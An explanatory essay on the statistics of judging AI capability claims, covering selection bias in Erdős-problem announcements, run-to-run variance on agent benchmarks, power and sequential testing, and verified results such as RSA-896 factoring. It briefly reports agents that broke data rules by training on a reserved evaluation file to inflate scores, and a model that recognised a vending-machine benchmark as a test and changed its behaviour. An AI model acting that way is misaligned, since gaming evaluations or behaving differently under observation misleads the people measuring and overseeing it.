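A screenshot alone can't show whether a bot was skilled or lucky, or whether the screenshot itself was forged. The account's address is more useful, because markets such as Polymarket record trades on a public blockchain, where anyone can see the losing bets along with the winning ones. Many moderate wins at fair-looking prices would be real evidence of an edge, but three winning long shots would not. Even then, the owner may have other accounts that lost, and the blockchain doesn't show whether a program or a person placed the bets. Someone who sells the bot can profit from the story even if the bot loses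 money. There is little public evidence on how many of these claims are true, and a claim that names no account deserves almost no weight.

### Ten Erdős problems

Mathematics has clearer examples because outsiders can check the result. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, maintains a website that lists more than 1,200 of them and marks each as open or solved.

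In October 2025, OpenAI researchers used GPT-5 to search for solutions to problems on Thomas Bloom's Erdős Problems website. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes how the news changed as it spread. The mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems and that he had not known about.

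The Decoder explains that "open" on Bloom's website meant only that he knew of no solution. Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing", and OpenAI's researchers deleted most of their posts. Sellke had accurately written "listed as open", but Weil introduced the error by changing this to "previously unsolved", which made a better story.

The claim would have looked doubtful to anyone who knew how often problems listed as open already had solutions. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Bloom changed the status of 111 problems from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that people had solved some of them years earlier. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind described a systematic search of 700 problems listed as open, which produced four new solutions and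 nine forgotten ones. On those figures, an AI model's "solution" was about twice as likely to be a rediscovery as a new proof.

In December 2025 Kevin Barreto, a student, and his friend Liam Price fed batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning Barreto announced what he believed was the first fully autonomous solution of an open Erdős problem by a language model. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the error and wrote that it was the second time he had fallen for this. By 4 January the pair had solved a different problem, and nobody could find an earlier proof.

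AI has since solved much harder problems. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an influential 1946 claim about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. Fields Medalist Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation". On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

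### What reporters pass on

Reporters covered both Weil's claim and its correction. But according to The Decoder, the embarrassment overshadowed GPT-5's real success in finding relevant papers that a specialist had missed.

Headlines about First Proof show how much framing can vary. Scientific American reported the June 2026 round under the title *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026), although the best system had answered six or seven of ten research problems. The headline of the organisers' October press release gave both the best system's nine out of ten and another system's failure to answer any. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) gave the number of papers in its headline, which is nearly twice the number of problems they covered, but its summary also gave the 4,000 problems that OpenAI had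 tried.

These examples don't show whether the press favours AI's successes or its failures, and the evidence on this is thin. A content analysis can count how many published articles are favourable, but it can't separate reporters' choices from those of developers, who filter the news before reporters see it. To isolate the reporters' choices, a researcher would need a complete list of the results reporters could have covered, including failures, and would then compare the coverage of each. First Proof's published results could serve as a small first list.

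### Failures are selected too

Absurd mistakes by AI models also make good stories. If a chatbot answers a billion questions a day and one answer in a million contains an absurd mistake, its users see about 1,000 such mistakes a day. Even if they post only one in ten, a reader could see a hundred new failures every day from a system that almost never fails this way.

djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that a few years ago people mocked the leading models because they couldn't multiply numbers consistently. A screenshot of a wrong answer was evidence that a model sometimes made errors, but it didn't show how often, because it could have come from a model that gets half its multiplications wrong or from one that gets 1% wrong.

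Weil's announcement itself became a viral failure. In the Bloomberg column *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) took it as the latest sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". Seven months later, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. The failure had been poor evidence of what AI could do in mathematics, partly because the error was in how a person described the result.

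All ten of the solutions claimed for GPT-5 were old, which suggests that it rarely if ever produced new ones in that search. Because GPT-5 had been searching the literature, the ten cases do not measure how often it could prove something new when asked to. DeepMind's search three months later looked for both old and new solutions, and four of its 13 solutions were new.

OpenAI's October 2026 release covered 372 problems, so its failure rate can be calculated. Within four days the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, according to Leech and colleagues. If each of these corrections concerned a different problem, they affected about 5% of the total, and withdrawals affected less than 1%. An article about the withdrawals alone could still make the whole collection look unreliable. Leech and colleagues call such repairs normal in advanced mathematics. Later checks may find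 more errors, although 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step.

The prompt can also cause a model to fail. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress on a problem when they told it the problem was unsolved, so they led it to believe the problem was easier. Someone who wanted evidence that the model could not do research mathematics could have got it by truthfully telling the model that the problem was unsolved.

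### Lists fixed in advance

Selection has much less effect if somebody fixes the list of attempts beforehand and publishes every result. The organisers of First Proof learned this from their first round in February 2026, when they posted ten unpublished problems and gave anyone a week to try them. The Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* reports that AI systems collectively solved at least six. But nobody counted the attempts, some solutions were nearly impossible to check, and outsiders often couldn't tell how much a mathematician had guided the AI.

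For the second round the organisers ran the tests themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the procedure:

1. Mathematicians supplied ten problems with proofs of at most eight pages that had never appeared in public. They agreed not to discuss the problems with AI systems beforehand, except in controlled tests that left the AI companies with no record.
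2. Each of four AI systems received all ten problems and had one attempt and 24 hours, with no human help.
3. The organisers replaced the systems' names with those of animals. At least two expert referees then graded each solution without knowing which system had written it.
4. The organisers published the solutions, referee reports, costs and logs, including those for the failures.

The four systems produced 39 solutions to the ten problems instead of 40, because one system had a technical fault on one problem. Referees passed at least one solution to seven of the problems. No system made substantial progress on one of the other three, a problem in metric geometry. According to the reports, three systems solved a problem in discrete geometry by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a similar case, and several solutions borrowed the author's wording without citing the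 paper.

In the October round, a system built on the freely downloadable model Kimi K3 cost about $2,000 to run and made major errors in every solution it submitted. If its developers had run the test privately, they would have had little reason to announce the result. The rules do not remove all selection, because teams volunteer their systems and may stay away if they expect to do badly.

A fixed list makes a success rate trustworthy, but the rate still depends on what is on the list. The table compares several efforts from 2026.

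| Effort | Problems tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's search of Erdős problems, January | 700 | 4, plus 9 old solutions found | 0.6% |
| A second DeepMind team on Erdős problems, May | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI's ten advances, August | not disclosed | 10 | unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| OpenAI's release, October | about 4,000 | about 234 in full | 6% |
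| GPT-6 Astra in First Proof, October | 10 | 7 | 70% |

GPT-6 Astra appears twice, with 3% on the Erdős problems and 70% on the First Proof problems. It had a budget of $300 for each Erdős problem and spent $36 on all ten First Proof problems, so money does not explain the difference. Every First Proof problem had a known human proof of at most 12 pages. The Erdős problems had no known proof, and Adamczewski and Bloom selected them for interest and difficulty from those still open in August 2026. By then people and AI systems had already solved many of the easier ones. Results on problems that survived earlier AI attempts understate what AI could do with the original list, which is a form of survivorship bias.

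The May figure also shows how the cost depends on whether it is counted per attempt or per solution. DeepMind's team reported a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If that was the cost of each attempt, then at $300 per attempt and about 39 attempts per solved problem, each solution would cost nearly $12,000.

### Famous problems that AI did not choose

An older list of problems avoids some of these difficulties, because its compilers could not have picked problems to suit an AI system. METR, which evaluates AI systems, used several such lists, including Hilbert's problems and the Millennium problems, in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026). It called this a crude measure but judged that mathematical discovery had probably accelerated.

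Lists like these also count the problems that remain open, so nobody can raise the share solved by reporting only the successes. A count of successes alone doesn't prevent this kind of selection. In December, djbinder wrote that AI systems, or people with heavy AI help, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months. Readers could tell from that total that such successes were no longer isolated, but not how many problems had been tried.

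Even the share of problems solved on a fixed list of famous ones is not an AI model's success rate, because it does not account for how many runs failed on each problem before a proof appeared or how much mathematicians helped. A laboratory that tries a problem 1,000 times and succeeds once adds as much to the share as one that succeeds at the first attempt.

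## How many runs does it take to measure an AI agent?

First Proof gave each AI system one attempt at each problem, and one success is weak evidence of how often an agent succeeds. At one-sided 95% confidence, it rules out only success rates below 5%, because an agent with a 5% success rate has a 5% chance of succeeding on its first attempt. Likewise, one failure rules out only rates above 95%.

If an agent succeeds in all of n runs, the lowest success rate that remains plausible is the one for which such a streak has a 5% chance:

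lowest plausible success rate = 0.05^(1/n)

Five successes in five runs rule out success rates below 55% at one-sided 95% confidence, and ten in ten rule out rates below 74%. If an agent succeeds in two of ten runs, the two-sided 95% confidence interval for its success rate is wide, from 2.5% to 56%.

A simpler formula covers agents that have never failed. If the failure rate is f, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − f)^n, which drops to 5% when f is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

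| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

To be confident that its agent deletes the wrong file less than once in 10,000 runs, a company would need about 30,000 runs without such an accident. The runs must also be independent and resemble the agent's real work.

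### pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an agent has a 20% success rate on a task, and its runs are independent. The chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed is pass^k:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

For ten runs, pass@10 is about 89% and pass^10 is about one in ten million. pass@k suits someone who can try repeatedly and recognise a correct answer, for example with a program that checks proofs. It is of little use without such a check. For example, a trader with ten strategies, one of them good, still doesn't know which to follow. pass^k suits someone who needs the agent to work every time, such as a shop that lets it handle ten refunds.

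Researchers estimate both from n runs of which c succeeded. With C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the estimates are

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction in the first formula is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only failures. Every set of k runs is a fair sample of what k attempts would produce, so these estimates are unbiased, or correct on average. Putting the observed rate c/n into the simpler formulas gives estimates that are, on average, too high for pass^k and too low for pass@k. For example, if two of ten runs succeed, the simpler formula puts pass^2 at 4%, but only one of the 45 possible pairs of runs, or 2.2%, consists of two successes.

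The estimate for a benchmark with many tasks is the average of the estimates for each task. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ran the same coding agent five times on each of 32 test cases. It passed the automatic checks every time in 15 cases, never in one case, and only sometimes in the other 16. The table shows the estimates calculated from these counts.

| k | pass@k | pass^k |
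|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| 2 | 85% | 60% |
| 5 | 97% | 47% |

The average success rate alone doesn't determine the last row. If every case had a 72.5% success rate, pass^5 would be 20%. It was 47% because the agent nearly always succeeded in some cases and often failed in others. But even a case with five successes out of five could plausibly have a true success rate of 55%, so some of the 15 stable cases may be less stable than they look.

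### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually choosing at random among the likely ones. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always pick the most probable token. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that scores varied about as much at temperature zero as at normal settings. Rounding errors in the hardware, which depend on how it groups requests, can change a token, and that changes the context for everything the model writes afterwards.

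In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero tried to improve Django, a web framework. Their first 93 tokens were identical. Then the first run wrote that it would search for a particular class, and the second wrote that it would check the source code. The first looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

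The environment also makes results vary, because websites change, simulated customers react differently and market prices move. Results can vary by chance even when researchers hold the data fixed. In Wang's trading backtests, runs that differed only in their random seed ended about 5 percentage points apart. Companies that host AI models can also change the hardware or the version behind a model's name without telling users.

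The software around a model often affects an agent's score more than luck does. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the coding model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks with one set of tools and 34.9% with another. Podivilov and colleagues gave GLM-5.1 a quality score of 67.3 when they hosted the model themselves and 60.6 when they used it through an outside service. Another model, Kimi K2.6, came last on their leaderboard, largely because that service garbled its requests to use tools. Repeating the test doesn't correct errors like this, because a hundred runs with the same garbled requests would give a precise score that was still a poor measure of the model.

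### More runs or more tasks?

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of the work that an agent might do, and a different sample would give a different score. If N tasks are a random sample and the agent attempts each one n times, the variance of its average score is

variance = B / N + W / (N × n)

B is the variance of true success rates between tasks. W is the variance of a single run around its task's true success rate, averaged over tasks. Running each task more times reduces only the second term, while adding tasks reduces both.

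The coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of 500 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between repetitions of the whole benchmark. If the tasks are a random sample of similar problems, its score has a standard error of 2.1 points after one run per task and 1.6 after ten. Even unlimited runs on the same 500 tasks would leave a standard error of 1.5 points. One run on each of 1,000 tasks would also bring it down to 1.5, with a fifth as many attempts as ten runs on each of 500 tasks.

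Small benchmarks therefore leave a lot of uncertainty, even when they are repeated carefully. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) gives Claude Sonnet 5.5 a success rate of 40% on 30 programming tasks, with an interval from 24% to 56%. In Android Developers' *Android Bench*, which has 100 tasks and five runs of each, the leading model scored 84.5%, with an interval from 79.9% to 88.8%. The second interval is narrower partly because the score is higher, and rates near 100% vary less, but mostly because the benchmark has more tasks.

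Ten runs of each of 30 tasks produce 300 results, but results from the same task resemble each other. If their correlation is 0.5, roughly what the DeepSWE-preview figures imply, the 300 results carry about as much information as 55 independent ones. For a success rate of 40%, the standard error is then 6.6 points, compared with 2.8 points if all 300 were independent. Clustered standard errors account for this correlation. In the simplest version, one averages the runs of each task and then calculates the standard error from the 30 averages. The same correction applies to tasks that share a source, such as several bugs in one program. The 32 cases in *AgentLens*, for instance, consist of 16 scenarios, each with a calm and an irritable simulated user.

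Comparing two agents is easier than measuring either one if both attempt the same tasks. A task that is hard for both lowers both scores and hardly affects the difference between them. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends comparing outcomes task by task for this reason. Suppose two agents each have the 2.1-point standard error from the example. The difference between their scores would have a standard error of 3.0 points on separate samples of tasks. On the same tasks, it would fall to 2.1 if each task were equally hard for both agents, and to somewhere between 2.1 and 3.0 if the difficulty differed.

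### Nine repetitions for a 2-point gain

Bjarnason and colleagues measured run-to-run variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automatic tests. They tested 12 configurations, covering every combination of three models, two sets of tools and two temperatures. They ran each configuration ten times on all 500 problems, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

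The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The highest and lowest of ten draws from a bell curve are about 3.1 standard deviations apart on average, so one should expect gaps of 2 to 6 points. With the median standard deviation, a developer who reported the best of ten scores would gain about 2.3 points, roughly the size of many published improvements.

The number of repetitions needed to detect a real difference follows from the same standard deviation, σ. If two agents each complete the benchmark n times, the difference between their averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level requires a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of passing, the true difference Δ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because luck will sometimes make the observed difference smaller than the true one. So

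Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

and therefore

n = 2 × 2.80² × (σ/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

With σ at 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 15.7 × 0.5625 = 8.8 repetitions for each agent, which rounds up to nine. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 35.3, which rounds up to 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of repetitions needed.

These figures are slightly too low, because the formula assumes that σ is known. If the researchers estimate σ from the same data, they need about one more repetition of each agent. The calculation also treats the 500 tasks as fixed. Nine repetitions can show which agent is better on these tasks, but the result may not carry over to others, because the choice of tasks adds uncertainty that repetition doesn't remove.

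### One task, 52 runs of each agent

A company that wants help with one particular job can't average over 500 tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied this situation with a program that predicts which flights will leave late. Each agent could edit the program, and the researchers scored the result on a million flights the agent never saw. The score, AUC, is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The original program scored 0.715.

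The researchers tested three agent programs with two language models each, and ran each of these six combinations 52 times. Leaving out runs that broke the rules, the averages of the six combinations differed by at most 0.0095, less than the standard deviation of 0.0107 between runs of the same combination. When the researchers compared two combinations on the same model by the average of three runs each, the worse one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that telling the agent programs apart reliably would take 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model.

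Even a clear improvement was easy to miss in a single run. Over about 150 runs of each model, a larger model raised the average score by 0.0091, or 7.1 standard errors. But with only one run of each, the smaller model would still have scored higher 28% of the time.

Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules about which data the program could use, and those ten included the seven highest scores. The top score, 0.829, was about eight standard deviations above average, which made luck an implausible explanation. In that run, the program had been trained on a labelled file reserved for evaluation. The best score within the rules was 0.770.

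Running an agent several times can be useful even when the runs are too few to rank the agents. Keeping the best result that followed the rules out of three runs raised the median score by 0.0081, nearly as much as switching to the larger model did. A file with known answers made it possible to identify the best attempt, as pass@k requires. But only about a third of the programs' improvement carried over to flights from the following year. More runs could not have revealed this, because all 52 runs of each combination used the same data.

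### Dramatic examples and typical ones

*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger spread on a single task. The benchmark has agents do office work in real business software and gives partial credit for each step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted one personnel task three times from the same starting point and scored 0, 0.21 and 0.68 out of 1. The average is 0.30, but with so few runs and so much variation, the 95% interval covers the entire scale.

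The researchers chose this example to show how much runs can vary, so it is not typical. Across the whole benchmark, keeping the best of three attempts instead of one raised the score by about 8 percentage points. The best of three draws from a bell curve averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so a typical task had a standard deviation of roughly 9 points between runs, compared with 35 points for the personnel task.

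*Backtrader-Bench* (Zhao and Raissi, 2026) asked 11 AI models 30 multiple-choice questions about the results of trading simulations, without letting them run code. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 76.7% correctly in a single run but averaged 64.3% over ten runs. The models' standard deviations between runs ranged from 1.1 to 8.0 points. Even if Claude's was 8.0, its single run was about 1.55 standard deviations above its average. That is unusual for a model chosen in advance, but among 11 models, the luckiest single run should be about 1.6 standard deviations above its model's average.

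### A year of running a vending machine

Performance is harder to measure on tasks with no upper limit on the score, such as making money, because one run can dominate the average. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested AI models on running a simulated vending machine. The better models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. In those runs, the models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or got stuck in irrelevant arguments from which they rarely recovered.

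The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives a model $500 and a simulated year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the location. Some suppliers try to cheat it and others go out of business. The score is the money in the bank at the end, averaged over five runs. In September 2026 the top of the leaderboard read:

| Model | Average final balance |
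|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± $1,338 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 ± $1,604 |

Whether GPT-6 Astra clearly leads depends on what the ± means. If it is the standard deviation between runs, GPT-6 Astra is 4.1 standard errors ahead of Claude Opus 5. If it is the standard error of the average, the lead is only 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Second place is undecided either way. Distinguishing two models $245 apart with this much noise would take about 750 runs of each, by the power formula, if the ± is a standard deviation, and about five times as many if it is a standard error.

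Later that month, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three models with six runs each. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. Andon Labs noted that a Grok model had beaten the newest Claude Opus for the first time. If both models' scores had a standard deviation of about $1,500, similar to others on the leaderboard, Grok's $1,302 lead is only 1.5 standard errors. In four further games where the models competed at the same location, Claude Opus 5.5 finished slightly ahead of Grok 4.7, and GPT-6 Sol again finished well ahead of both.

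More runs would not correct an error that affects every run. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th on a vending-machine benchmark. According to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, the model realised that it was being tested and recalled details from the benchmark's paper. It suspected that complaints and supplier failures were part of the test, placed only small orders and bargained weakly. If it would act more boldly in a real business, its average over any number of runs would understate its ability.

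### Mean or median?

Andon Labs has also tried the experiment with real money in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where three models each started five businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000 in capital and the models received no human help. All 15 businesses lost money.

| Model | Results of the five businesses | Mean | Median | Total sales |
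|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | −$18, −$30, −$64, −$81, −$254 | −$89 | −$64 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | −$95, −$104, −$134, −$177, −$503 | −$203 | −$134 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | −$130, −$265, −$273, −$303, −$311 | −$256 | −$273 | 1 |

Half of Claude's total loss came from one business, which sold funeral programmes. Without it, Claude's mean would be −$128. The means of Claude and GPT-6.2 Astra differ by about 1.3 standard errors, so the order of the top two could easily be luck. GPT-6.2 Astra also sold nothing, and won mainly because it spent little. There is much stronger evidence that the businesses tend to lose money. If Claude's typical business at least broke even over such a short period, and the five results were independent, the chance of five losses would be at most 1 in 32.

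An investor who owns hundreds of such businesses cares about the mean, because it determines the total profit. Someone who starts a single business may care more about the median, since half of all businesses do better and half do worse. If four businesses each end with $1,000 and a fifth ends with $50,000, the mean is $10,800 and the median is $1,000.

The Vending-Bench leaderboard also offers the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n balances, which is about $2,190 in this example. It suits someone who reinvests everything, because their growth compounds. But a single balance near zero lowers it sharply.

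A mean that depends on one run is also very uncertain. Suppose that n − 1 runs earn nothing and one earns X. The mean is X/n, and its standard error, by the usual formula, is also X/n. The mean is therefore exactly one standard error above zero, whether X is $100 or $100 million, so the result will never be significant in an ordinary t-test, even if luck could not have produced it.

### When runs are expensive

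Andon Labs reports that a simulated year costs $104 with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. At $476 a run, the 1,500 runs needed to separate second place from third would cost about $700,000. Few people need to know which of two models earns $245 more. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka advise planning enough runs to detect the smallest difference that would change a decision, which is often affordable.

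Sequential testing saves runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The classic method, developed by the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s, updates a likelihood ratio after every run. Suppose a seller says an agent succeeds 50% of the time, and a buyer suspects the true rate is 20%. Each success is 2.5 times as probable at the higher rate, and each failure is 0.625 times as probable. The buyer multiplies these numbers together, one for each run, and stops when the product reaches 19 or falls to 1/19, which keeps the chance of either error at about 5%. If the first four runs all succeed, the buyer accepts the seller's figure, and if the first seven all fail, the buyer rejects it. The test takes about 14 runs on average, while a test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates needs between 25 and 30.

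The buyer has to choose the stopping rule before testing starts. Someone who checks an ordinary 5% test at ten evenly spaced points, and stops at the first significant result, will falsely find a difference between two identical agents about 19% of the time. If the buyer picked the agent because of one impressive run, that run should not count toward the new test.

Partial credit gives more information per run. Pass-or-fail checks are one of six equally weighted components in Podivilov and colleagues' quality score, but they caused 60.5% of the variance between repeated runs. A language model graded the other five on a scale, and those grades varied less. In *SaaS-Bench*, the best models completed only four of 106 tasks and several others completed two, far too few to rank them. Their partial scores ranged from about 23% to 44%.

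But an agent can earn high partial credit and still fail most of its tasks. On the 30 Android tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 80.9% of the way to a solution on average and finished 40% of them. If a task has 12 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, independently, it completes the whole task only 54% of the time. The steps also don't provide independent evidence. In one task with 18 checks, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10 of 33 points by registering a customer as a person instead of a company. GPT-5.4 completed as many tasks as any other model in *SaaS-Bench*, although its partial score was 7 points below the best. A buyer who needs finished work should therefore use partial scores to choose a shortlist of agents, and then check how often those agents finish.

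One run of each agent is enough when the difference between them is large compared with the noise. With n set to 1, the power formula gives a minimum true difference of about four standard deviations, or about 6 points on SWE-benchVerified, where the median standard deviation was 1.5 points. Devstral-2's results with two sets of tools differed by 29 points, which would have been obvious from one run with each set. Zhao and Raissi tested four of their systems only once with the ability to run code, and each scored 17 to 30 points above its ten-run average without it. The smallest gain is only about twice the largest standard deviation they found, but all four systems improved.

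A difference of 2.8 standard deviations is enough when comparing an agent with a fixed number instead of another agent. The typical agent in the flight experiment improved on the original program by about 2.7 standard deviations, so a single run would usually have shown that such agents can improve it. In each case the standard deviation has to come from other data, such as earlier repeated runs of a similar agent on similar tasks, because one run can't show how much runs vary.

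## When is a single success enough?

One success can establish a capability if an agent without it would almost never have succeeded, even over all the attempts behind the story, and if somebody can check the result. Let p be the chance that a capable agent succeeds in one attempt, and q the chance that an incapable one does. If an observer learns that at least one of N independent attempts succeeded,

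likelihood ratio = [1 − (1 − p)^N] / [1 − (1 − q)^N]

The likelihood ratio for at least one success in N attempts is the probability of that result for a capable agent divided by its probability for an incapable one. If p and q are their respective chances of success on each attempt, the numerator can't exceed 1, and the denominator is about N × q when that product is small. The ratio can therefore reach a billion if N × q is one in a billion. A capable agent may also fail nearly every time. If N × p is small too, the ratio is about p/q whatever N is, so many failures don't weaken the evidence that the agent can do the task.

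### A doubled account and two prime numbers

In the Alpha Arena trading contest, at least one of six random traders would have matched the leading model about 47% of the time. Even if skilled models were certain to do that well, the likelihood ratio in favor of skill would be only 1/0.47, or about 2.1.

Factoring a large number, which means finding the primes that multiply to give it, is very different. RSA encryption is secure only as long as nobody can do this for the numbers it uses. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives two 135-digit primes whose product is RSA-896, a published challenge number with 270 decimal digits (896 bits). There are about 3 × 10^132 primes with 135 digits, so a random guess has less than one chance in 10^132 of hitting either factor. Even a trillion guesses a second since the Big Bang would have had less than one chance in 10^100 of finding one.

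Anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors. They end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391. A computer can check the other digits in a fraction of a second.

It matters that the number was a public challenge, because anyone can multiply two large primes and then announce that an AI agent has factored the product. The answer must also be new, a requirement that the claim about ten Erdős problems did not meet.

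If the check is unreliable, luck becomes a plausible explanation again. Suppose a referee accepts one in 100 flawed proofs. An agent that can't prove anything but submits 50 flawed proofs has a 39% chance of getting at least one accepted. If a computer checks the proofs in Lean, that chance is close to zero. People still have to confirm that the statement proved in Lean is the one they care about, as Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*.

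### RSA-896

Stephen Weis, who works at Anthropic, factored RSA-896 with Claude on 19 September 2026. It was the second factoring record in 16 days (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020, until Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits with the company's Devin agent.

Claude's part was mostly engineering. According to *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of Weis's announcement, Claude adapted an existing factoring program, CADO-NFS, to run on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. It then managed the computation on up to 2,048 otherwise idle GPUs. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that this took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, an average of roughly 1,100 GPUs at a time. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $525,000, but using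 idle chips costs their owner much less.

The number of failed attempts hardly matters here, because once the program works and has enough computing time, it will almost certainly find the factors. Earlier failures would add to the resources used, but they wouldn't make luck a more likely explanation.

It is harder to say how much credit belongs to Claude. People had invented the algorithm (the number field sieve) and written the original program. Weis chose the target and had access to a data center. He also said that the work had not made the algorithm meaningfully faster. By the standard formula for the algorithm's running time, factoring RSA-896 takes only about seven times as much computation as the 829-bit record, so some of the progress may have come from more hardware. Lu's record makes it less likely that the result depended on one exceptional person or one particular model, but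 he too started from existing software. One could measure Claude's contribution by giving similar engineers the same GPUs, with and without an AI agent, and comparing how long they took.

The result doesn't show that much larger numbers can be factored. The same formula implies that factoring a 2,048-bit key, a common size today, would take tens of billions of times as much computation as factoring RSA-896.

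### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is better evidence of what AI can do without people. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to n variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition joins three variables, or their negations, with "or". Trying every assignment takes 2^n steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero.

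AI models at two companies found algorithms that need fewer. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's, for m conditions, as

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

where O( ) hides constant factors. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. OpenAI and Anthropic both supplied Lean proofs, although OpenAI's covers a slightly weaker bound.

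Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with 14 million output tokens and no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. At, say, $50 per million tokens, the run would cost $700. Anthropic doesn't say how many other runs failed. If only one run in 1,000 succeeded and the failures were as long, the model would be just as capable, but each success would cost $700,000 on average.

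OpenAI announced its result on 26 October. Earlier that month, it had said how many problems it attempted for its large release, but that count doesn't cover this result.

Two companies' models solved the same famous problem within weeks of each other. This could happen even if such successes were still rare rather than routine, because both companies work on many problems. If each had tried the same 4,000 problems, with an independent 1% chance of solving any one of them, there would be about a one in three chance that they shared at least one success.

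People contributed more to explaining the result than to finding it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asks outside experts, including Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves for this result, to organise the study of them. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days of the announcements, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another a month after the announcements.

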